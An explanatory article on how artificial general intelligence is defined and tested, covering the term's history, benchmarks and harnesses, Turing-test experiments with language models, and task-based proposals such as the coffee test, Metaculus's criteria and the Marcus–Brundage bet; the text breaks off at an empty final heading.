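# Defining and testing artificial general intelligence, and the proposal of "artificial capable intelligence"

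## What the term means and what a test of it would need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad abilities at or near the human level, as opposed to one built for a single job, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. Beyond that, researchers and companies disagree about which abilities count, which people the system has to match, and how to tell whether it has matched them. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), a critical study of how today's commercial models came about, starts from the observation that no agreed definition exists.

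Attempts to avoid the problem are older than the term. In 1950 Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a conversational game. Others have since proposed lists of tasks, a mathematical formula, graded scales, batteries of psychological tests and measures of economic output. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that people watch for a nearer-term development, AI that can achieve complex goals with minimal oversight, which he named "artificial capable intelligence" (ACI). His test is whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million with little human help.

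### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud feared that fully automated arms production would destabilise relations between rival powers, and he needed a name for the kind of AI that could run it. His "advanced artificial general intelligence" had to rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a person, from running a mine to planning a battle. It did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as it could do this work.

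Hardly anyone noticed this first use, and the phrase was later coined again. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because, as he put it in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out under that title in 2005.

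The editors had passed over the existing phrase "strong AI" because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed a rude name for a program like Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. The philosopher John Searle had also given "strong AI" another meaning, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Goertzel acknowledged that the replacement, "artificial general intelligence", had faults too, since no real system is ever completely general and nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is. Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

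For some years only a small group of outsiders used the term. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Goertzel tells Musser that people who talked about building thinking machines in the 1990s were regarded as cranks. Companies later adopted the term. OpenAI's stated mission, which Mind Matters quotes from MIT Technology Review, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment group SoftBank, announced at a White House press conference that AGI was coming "very, very soon". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes him to illustrate its complaint that AGI is a vague word that attracts money and helps executives avoid accountability. The essay is a polemic, but one part of its complaint does not depend on its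 politics. Many definitions of AGI come from the firms that sell the systems, as Fletcher and Khan also note, and each firm has reasons to prefer a wording that suits its own products.

Companies are more careful in documents they are legally answerable for. In *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, Caporal reports that the investment publisher The Motley Fool searched filings with the US securities regulator from January 2023 to mid-October 2026. It found 29 companies that used "AGI", "superintelligence" or a close variant about their own business, 21 of which began after June 2025. Of the 515 large listed companies whose annual reports it checked for 2026, 437 mentioned AI and only one, Meta, used AGI language.

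Labels can also change while the technology stays the same. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new name covers the same technologies that the old one covered in law, and officials had 60 days to propose a statutory definition. Before the order, researchers had used "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX adopted the new usage on their next earnings calls, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI".

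### Models, agents, benchmarks and harnesses

Nearly all the systems that people now propose as candidates for AGI are built on language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word in a passage. Musser explains that doing this well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. A model trained this way can translate, summarise, write software and answer questions that nobody prepared it for. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in the same article that this open-endedness already amounts to generality. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

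A model by itself only takes in and produces text, images or sound. An agent is a system that uses a model to act over many steps towards a goal somebody has set. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* gives everyday examples of agents using web browsers and other applications to send an email, book a table or manage a calendar without asking for instructions at each stage.

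Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model scores a point when its final answer exactly matches the correct one. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems all score so near the top that it no longer distinguishes them. Comparing those systems then requires a harder benchmark.

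Testers always run a model inside a harness, the software that passes the model its inputs, gives it access to tools, keeps its notes and recovers from errors. Any score they report therefore depends partly on their choice of harness. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece by an engineer, argues that differences between harnesses explain why models with near-identical scores can perform differently in practice. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives a measured example of how much a harness can matter. It reports two results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark organisation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

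### From a definition to a test

An operational test is a procedure for deciding whether a term applies, with a result that competent observers would agree on. For example, a sprinter holds the women's 100-metre record if she has run the distance faster than any other woman, with a following wind of no more than two metres per second, and the governing body has ratified the result. People rarely argue about whether she holds the record, though they may argue about whether she is the greatest sprinter in history.

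A test for AGI would need the same parts, but most definitions include few of them. One such definition is "better than the average person at most cognitive tasks", which is close to a Google DeepMind wording that Fletcher and Khan quote.

| Part of a test | What somebody has to settle | What the example supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of measurement | What the score counts: correct answers, hours of work, money earned | "Better", which could mean more accurate, faster or cheaper |
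| Set of tasks | Which tasks, and how to choose them from all the possible ones | "Cognitive", with no list |
| Reference class | The people with whom to compare the system | "The average person", of unstated age, country and training |
| Threshold | The score at which the system passes | "Most" |
| Test conditions | Time, tools, number of attempts, harness, human help | Nothing |
| Judge | Who may declare a pass | Nothing |

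The reference class, meaning the people a system is compared with, seems to be the one part this definition fixes, but it is also the part most likely to mislead. An average person cannot read a chest X-ray or draft a commercial lease, so a system compared with people in general would only have to score slightly above zero on most specialist tasks. If it is instead compared with the average radiologist on X-rays and the average lawyer on leases, it has to equal a panel of professionals, which no single human does. Fletcher and Khan list further readings of such definitions, including comparison with the best human at each task and with humanity as a whole.

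The word "most" is also ambiguous. Suppose a system beats the average adult on 70 of 100 listed tasks. It passes if "most" means more than half and fails if it means nine in ten. The result also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If the 30 tasks it fails are ones that people do all day long, such as remembering what a colleague said yesterday, an examiner who weights tasks by the time people spend on them may put the same system below half.

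*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the well-educated adult as its reference class. Its tasks cover ten broad areas, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and hearing, taken from a long-established psychological theory of human abilities. Each area is worth ten points, and AGI means a score of 100%. Under its proposal, anyone may act as the judge, assessing a system by hand with the best evaluations available at the time. On this scale GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The test conditions are the least precisely defined part, because the framework specifies tasks without fixing one dataset or procedure.

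Who judges whether a system is AGI matters most when the judgment has consequences. Fletcher and Khan point out that under the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft, independent experts must verify any declaration of AGI. Public announcements don't require such verification. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society observes that he gave no definition, test or threshold.

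### What a score is evidence for

A test can have every part in the table and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they wanted to measure qualities, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example from mathematics. The AIME is a school competition taken without calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's high score on AIME problems is therefore weak evidence about how it would handle larger numbers, although "mathematical reasoning" would seem to include those too.

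A test's validity depends on whether its tasks cover every important part of the quality being measured, whether its scores predict performance in real work, and whether they reflect something irrelevant, such as skill at following formatting instructions. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine these kinds of questions for 445 benchmarks from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. About a third included a comparison with human performance, which is necessary to support a claim of "human level" ability, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Even so, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026),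 AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves.

General intelligence is especially hard to test for in a machine. In people, abilities tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists call the common element the g factor, and it is the reason a fairly short test can give some idea of a person's overall ability. Examiners cannot assume the same pattern in an AI system. In the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a combination that in a person would suggest severe amnesia. Researchers call such a profile jagged. When a system has a jagged profile, examiners may be wrong to infer from its success on a hard test that it can pass an easier one, although that inference is safe for a human candidate.

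What a test result proves also depends on whether the test checks a necessary or a sufficient condition for AGI. Every AGI must meet a necessary condition, so a system that fails it is ruled out, but one that passes may still not be an AGI. A sufficient condition is one that only an AGI could meet, so passing is proof of AGI, but failing doesn't rule it out. Playing chess well is neither necessary nor sufficient, since many intelligent people play badly and Deep Blue played superbly but could do nothing else. Being able to learn something one day and use it the next is a plausible necessary condition. Gubrud's standard of replacing people in nearly any industrial or military operation looks sufficient, since it is hard to see what more a sceptic could ask for, but a system might fail it only because it lacks a robot body.

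Writers often confuse necessary and sufficient conditions for general intelligence. The 100% mark of Hendrycks and colleagues may well be sufficient for general intelligence in the ordinary sense of the words. It can hardly be necessary, because a deaf adult would lose points on hearing, and nobody would conclude that deaf adults lack general intelligence. Fletcher and Khan regard success on ordinary benchmarks as probably necessary but certainly insufficient evidence for AGI. They are right to say "probably", because failing a benchmark can also be misleading. Bean and colleagues found that about a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a set format that can itself be difficult for models to produce. A model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket scores the same as one that couldn't solve it.

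## Turing's imitation game and the models that passed it

Alan Turing begins *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" He had no agreed definition to work from and did not supply one. He thought it absurd to answer the question by looking at how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", because that would turn it into an opinion poll. He replaced the original question with one about a game, which he could state in fairly unambiguous terms and which somebody could in principle settle by playing.

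### How the game works

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator sits alone in a room and exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for example by describing a woman's haircut when asked about the length of his hair. The woman tries to help, but insisting that she is the woman does little good because the man can say the same. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

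Typed messages hide the players' appearance and voice, but the interrogator can still ask about almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem, and takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, giving 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not point out the error, but later in the paper he says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

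Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures belong to a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, though people often take them for the rules of the test. Turing predicted as well that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

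### What Turing left open

Turing's own criterion compares the machine with men playing the original game. If interrogators catch the man in 60 games out of 100, the machine has to fool them in 40. Experimenters usually skip the game between a man and a woman and test whether interrogators can beat guessing, which sets the pass mark at 50%. Turing's forecast, when used as the standard, sets it at only 30%. A machine that fools interrogators in 35% of its games therefore passes by the forecast and fails by the usual standard. To judge it by Turing's original criterion, experimenters would first have to run the game with men.

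Turing is equally vague about the players. He mentions an average interrogator in his forecast but never says whether an expert would be a fairer judge, how many judges to use, or whether they may practise. He is also inconsistent about whom the machine should imitate, since the other witness is a woman at the start of the paper and a man later. Recent accounts of the rules disagree too. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes the original as a conversation between one person and one machine, and *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* gives the interrogator unlimited time.

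Turing had little reason to be stricter, because he wasn't drafting a laboratory protocol. He acknowledged that somebody could try the experiment at once and compile statistics, but he was asking whether any imaginable computer would do well, not whether the computers of 1950 would. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004), remembered the paper as propaganda more than as a deep contribution to philosophy. Turing wanted people to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently.

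### The experiment by Jones and Bergen

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that two language models had passed the three-player game. A journal version with an additional experiment, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, followed in May 2026. In earlier three-player tests of older language models, interrogators had picked out the machine more than 90% of the time.

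Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at UC San Diego, had to settle details that Turing left open. Their participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with an AI system, and had up to five minutes before choosing the human. Both witnesses tried to appear human. A system would pass if interrogators did not identify the real person significantly more often than chance. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

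The systems were GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple hand-written rules. ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators weren't choosing at random. If they were, every system, including ELIZA, would score about 50%, and a pass would not be evidence that a system could imitate a human.

Jones and Bergen prompted all the language models that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. The prompt also included background such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also given the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took each system for the human.

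| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat its human opponents significantly more often than chance among both the undergraduates and the Prolific participants. LLaMa with the persona was about level with people among the undergraduates and ahead of them on Prolific. Without the persona, both models failed with the undergraduates, but their scores on Prolific were not significantly below 50%. By the looser standard of Turing's forecast, both models would pass on their combined scores even without the persona, and only ELIZA and GPT-4o would fail.

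Because five minutes is a short time to identify a machine, the additional experiment allowed 15. It used 205 new participants from Prolific and 396 games, with GPT-5 replacing GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had since retired. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Even with the extra time, they could not reliably tell GPT-5 or LLaMa from a person, although GPT-5's lead over people was much smaller than GPT-4.5's had been.

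A separate group has since obtained a similar result in Finnish. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran the game with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit, and had predicted that the model would fail. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 47% of the time, wrong 44% of the time, and undecided in the rest. With so few games, the judges' true success rate could be anywhere from about one-third to two-thirds. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was so that it could match the length, which may have helped it.

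### Imitation and intelligence

Turing foresaw the complaint that his game rewards imitation. He conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose for that reason, just as a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. But he wrote that this objection need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. He was treating success in the game as a sufficient condition for thinking, but not a necessary one. It is harder to settle whether a machine could pass without much intelligence.

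He defended the test on that point by comparing it to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined an interrogator asking a sonnet writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the writer replying that it wouldn't scan. He thought a machine that kept up such answers under sustained questioning would be hard to dismiss as a trick.

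Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's style of writing. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable grounds for a correct verdict, so a model could improve its chances by hiding what it knew. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models were winning because they made mistakes like a human would. He and Jones suggest that the game now measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human.

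The scores also suggest that the test is not a good measure of intelligence. The persona raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73% without improving its mathematics or reasoning. GPT-4o can write software and translate between languages, yet it did no better than ELIZA, which can do neither.

Jones and Bergen argue that the models did not win by tricks alone, because interrogators compare the machine directly with a person, so it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This seems to overrate the test. If interrogators wrongly believe that machines cannot write slang, a model that uses slang has an advantage over a person who writes tidily, and putting the two side by side makes the mistake more likely. Something similar happened in Finland, where Segersven and Henttonen counted 23 judgments that cited colloquial Finnish as the mark of a human. Two were correct, six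 were undecided, and 15 were wrong, because the model was usually the one writing colloquially.

Interrogators may also fail to tell two witnesses apart even when they differ. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing judges pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a model. When the model was GPT-5, a simple statistical classifier using features such as punctuation and typing errors could identify the source about 92% of the time. On a scale where zero means guessing, human judges scored 0.77 when asked to find the AI's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the human's. GPT-5, acting as the judge, scored about 2 on both tasks. However, the judges saw only single answers and could not ask follow-up questions.

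*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original game by reusing 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute experiments. Human judges had identified the person in 55% of the pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, in 89%. When the witness had a persona, accuracy fell to 40% for humans and 59% for Claude, while GPTZero's held steady. The models still passed Turing's test, since his forecast was about average human interrogators, but their typed conversation remained distinguishable from that of people.

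### Who deserves credit for the persona

Another objection is that the people who wrote the persona did part of the model's work. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and that a language model without them would fail trivially, by identifying itself as an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. Jones and Bergen concede that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, when told only to seem human, were poor at working out how to do so.

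The Finnish experiment weakens this objection for newer models. Segersven and Henttonen described their study to the model in a few sentences and asked it to propose a prompt for a convincing imitator. It proposed the persona of a Finnish student or young worker who forgets details, writes in incomplete sentences and sometimes dodges questions. The researchers added only the instruction about length. They still had to ask for a persona, but they didn't have to know what would make one convincing.

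### Whether the critics changed the standard

A defender of the models can answer all these objections by saying that the machines met Turing's standard and the critics then asked for something else. Turing half expected critics to do this. He noticed that people were seldom impressed when shown how a machine might do something supposedly beyond it, because they felt that any mechanical method must be "rather base".

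The defender is right on the facts. The models met the terms of Turing's forecast about 25 years late, and also met the stricter 50% standard. But the main objections are much older than the models. Jones and Bergen cite a 1964 article, among other works, for the complaint that human judges are too fallible, and by the early 1980s John Searle and Ned Block were arguing that a machine could produce the right conversation without any understanding. People who hold those views have not changed their standard. The accusation is fairer against anyone who treated the game as the threshold for machine intelligence until a machine reached it.

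The experiments show that a language model can take a person's place in a text conversation of five to fifteen minutes without most people noticing. Some writers now cite the 73% figure as evidence that AGI has arrived, which is a broader claim than the experiments support. The finding matters a good deal for fraud and for trust online, especially as neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's studies reliably better at spotting the models. Jones and Bergen suggest trying sessions of an hour or more, expert interrogators, and payment for correct answers. Even those versions would test only conversation, which is why Mustafa Suleyman wanted a test of what an AI system can do.

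## Single feats and lists of tasks

Researchers judged machines by what they could do long before Suleyman proposed his test. In the early decades of AI, they treated feats such as proving theorems and playing chess as signs of intelligence, but a program as narrow as Deep Blue could master chess. Other proposals name feats that seem to need many abilities at once. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes him alongside a later, simpler proposal, the coffee test.

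### The coffee test

People often credit the coffee test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A machine passes if it can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. It has to find the kitchen, recognise a coffee maker it has never seen, and search the cupboards for filters and ground coffee. Foresight Institute's *AI: how close are we?* treats the feat as shorthand for the complexity and adaptability a robot would need in ordinary surroundings.

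This test would be easier to run than most tests of AGI. Examiners need a robot, some volunteers' homes, a time limit and a rule about how much help the robot may have, and anyone can judge the result by checking whether there is coffee in the pot. Around 2010, Foresight Institute doubted that any existing robot could come close to passing, but that assessment is too old to count against today's robots. The institute expected robots to become usable in another decade and skilful in the decade after that.

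Passing the coffee test is not necessary for general intelligence. A brilliant person who cannot walk or use their hands might fail, and a language model without a body fails however intelligent it is. Passing isn't sufficient either, because a company could train a robot in thousands of kitchens until it could make coffee anywhere but still couldn't do the laundry. Examiners could prevent this by not announcing the chore until the day of the test, but they would then be testing housework in general.

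### The robot student and the employment test

Goertzel's robot student test requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as other students do, and earn a degree. The university supplies the syllabus, the examiners and the pass mark, so the test's designer doesn't have to invent them. Developers often try language models on university-level exam papers, but that covers only a small part of the test. A robot starting a four-year course today would graduate with a four-year-old model. If its developers replaced the model along the way, it would be hard to say which system had earned the degree.

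A degree can't be necessary for general intelligence, since most people don't have one. It comes closer to being sufficient, because a student has to learn unfamiliar subjects over several years and work with other people. Language models are good at written exams, so a degree that depended entirely on essays would be weaker evidence than one with laboratory work and group projects.

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed the employment test in 2005. To pass, an AI system must be able to do the jobs that people are ordinarily paid to do, and researchers can measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines do acceptably. A full trial would need a list of occupations, a fair way of sampling them, and an experienced judge for each. In practice, researchers test systems on small samples of work, and employers learn whether machines can do the rest when they try to automate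 it.

The employment test is the most convincing of these as a sufficient condition for general intelligence, provided that one system does all the jobs. Otherwise, single-purpose machines such as dishwashers and combine harvesters would raise the score. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that could learn a job as a person does, rather than a separate machine for each job. Like Gubrud's standard, the test is not a necessary condition, since a generally intelligent system could fail at jobs that need hands or that customers want a human to do.

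### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training an AI system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. Einstein completed the theory, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, in 1915. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*, Hassabis said that a system that managed this would be AGI. The year before, according to Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, he had said he was looking for a system that could invent a new Riemann hypothesis (the original is a famous unsolved problem in mathematics) or find relativity with the information that Einstein had.

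Preparing the training data would be difficult. Developers would have to remove later editions, modern introductions and catalogue notes from the collection of old texts, since a stray sentence about curved space could give the answer away. They would also have far less text than current models learn from, so a failure might only show that the system had too little training data. The developers know the answer and could leak it through the exercises they write. Einstein had already published some of the central ideas by 1911, including a prediction that gravity bends light, so the system would start partway through the problem.

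Hassabis does not say how many attempts the system is allowed. If it produces a million theories and a physicist picks out the right one, the physicist has done much of the work of finding it.

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities. Almost nobody could have discovered general relativity, so a system could fail the Einstein test and still be AGI by his definition. Passing would be astonishing, but it would not show the consistency that he thinks today's systems lack, since they sometimes get simple mathematics problems wrong.

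### Metaculus's two lists

A list of tasks can cover more abilities than a single feat. Two of the best-known lists come from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Its questions need definite answers, so the people who write them have to specify exactly what would count. One question is about the first "weakly general AI", and the other is about the first "general AI system". Each has four conditions, and a single system has to meet all four.

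| Question | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reportedly met, but open to dispute |
| Weakly general AI | Score at least 90% on a Winograd Schema Challenge | Reportedly met |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Reportedly met |
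| Weakly general AI | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen image, with less than 100 hours of play | Not met as of February 2026 |
| General AI system | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine | Much longer than the 15-minute games that GPT-5 passed |
| General AI system | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions | Needs a robot, so a language model alone cannot meet it |
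| General AI system | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average | Leading models exceed the average; the minimum for every subject is harder to meet |
| General AI system | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Developers now mostly report results on newer benchmarks |

*How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises the four conditions for weakly general AI, all of which a typical college-educated person should find easy. The SAT condition doesn't fit that description well, since about three-quarters of the students who take the exam score below the required 75th percentile.

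Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, considered three of the four conditions met. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT. But these are three different models, and the rules require a "unified" system. Matuschak quotes the rule, which says the system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question, and not just be a set of specialised parts. Newer models can probably manage all three tasks, so the main obstacle is the fourth condition, a video game from 1984.

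Developers have little commercial reason to make a language model play *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the condition may remain unmet even if a current model could meet it. One trader in the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. In July 2026, Metaculus's forecasters still didn't expect weak AGI until 2028.

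The Turing test condition has also become harder to judge. It refers to the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest last held in 2019, so people now have to argue about what would be equivalent to winning it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considered this the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. Metaculus's administrators noted that the contest's judges had asked the chatbots Winograd questions. The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiments mostly made small talk. A strict reader could therefore reject GPT-4.5's pass and count only two conditions as met.

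The stronger list requires a system to score 75% in every MMLU subject, so a faulty answer key in one subject could make it fail. But the question can also close without a demonstration, based on a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the conditions or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small play-money market on Manifold, the creator worries that a rigid model, unable to develop any truly new abilities, might still satisfy the list.

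### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published a bet on how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a sceptic of current AI. Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. They agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

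They anticipated the trouble with *Montezuma's Revenge* by letting a task count even if no one has built a system for it, as long as the judges conclude that someone could do so with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

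The judges do not have to rule yet, and the available assessments are informal. At the end of 2025, before any of the 2026 models came out, Taylor thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but could not do any four of the ten. In September 2026 Marcus, who is a party to the bet, wrote in a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI* that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. He gave no task-by-task reasons in that remark. The table shows how a judge could assess each task and the closest evidence, if any.

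| Task | Expected of | How to judge it, and the closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adults | Viewers can check the summary; the laughter is harder to score |
| Read new novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adults | Taylor thought this perhaps possible in 2025; Marcus disagrees |
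| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Ordinary adults | Editors can check the facts but may disagree about "engaging" |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adults | GPT-6 Astra does well on unfamiliar games built for testing |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Experts | Lawyers can look up every case but may differ on what is persuasive |
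| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Experts | Testing can find bugs but rarely proves that none remain |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | The most proficient people | A matter of taste, even among prize juries |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The most proficient people | Also a matter of taste |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The most proficient people | Recognition can take decades; OpenAI has claimed a major result in mathematics |
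| Convert proofs from mathematical papers into a form that software can check | The most proficient people | Software can check the result; Astra has formalised at least one major proof |

The evidence on video games comes from ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Astra worked out the mechanics of unfamiliar environments and wrote them as logical rules. These skills are much of what the task requires, but the task covers almost any new video game, while the benchmark's environments are purpose-built puzzles.

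The mathematical evidence concerns the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society, an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proposed solution, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. In September 2026 the proof still awaited independent scrutiny. The bet also includes a broader test for formalising proofs, which is now the most precise item on the list. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original task, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics and required success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas.

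The requirement of eight points sets a very high standard. A system that succeeded at all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still need two of the four that test the limits of human ability. Even if one of those two were formalising proofs, it would also have to write at the level of a Pulitzer or an Oscar, or make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Hardly any human could reach eight. The biographies and obituaries, which are listed as an "ordinary" task, are also harder than that label suggests, because a later clarification requires them to match those in the *New York Times*.

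Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and accuses critics such as Marcus of moving the goalposts. The first complaint is fair, but the second is weaker, because Marcus took the tasks from challenges he had published in 2023 and 2024. Marcus and Brundage also presented eight successes as strong evidence of generality and never said that a general system must achieve them.

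### Checkable tasks and general ability

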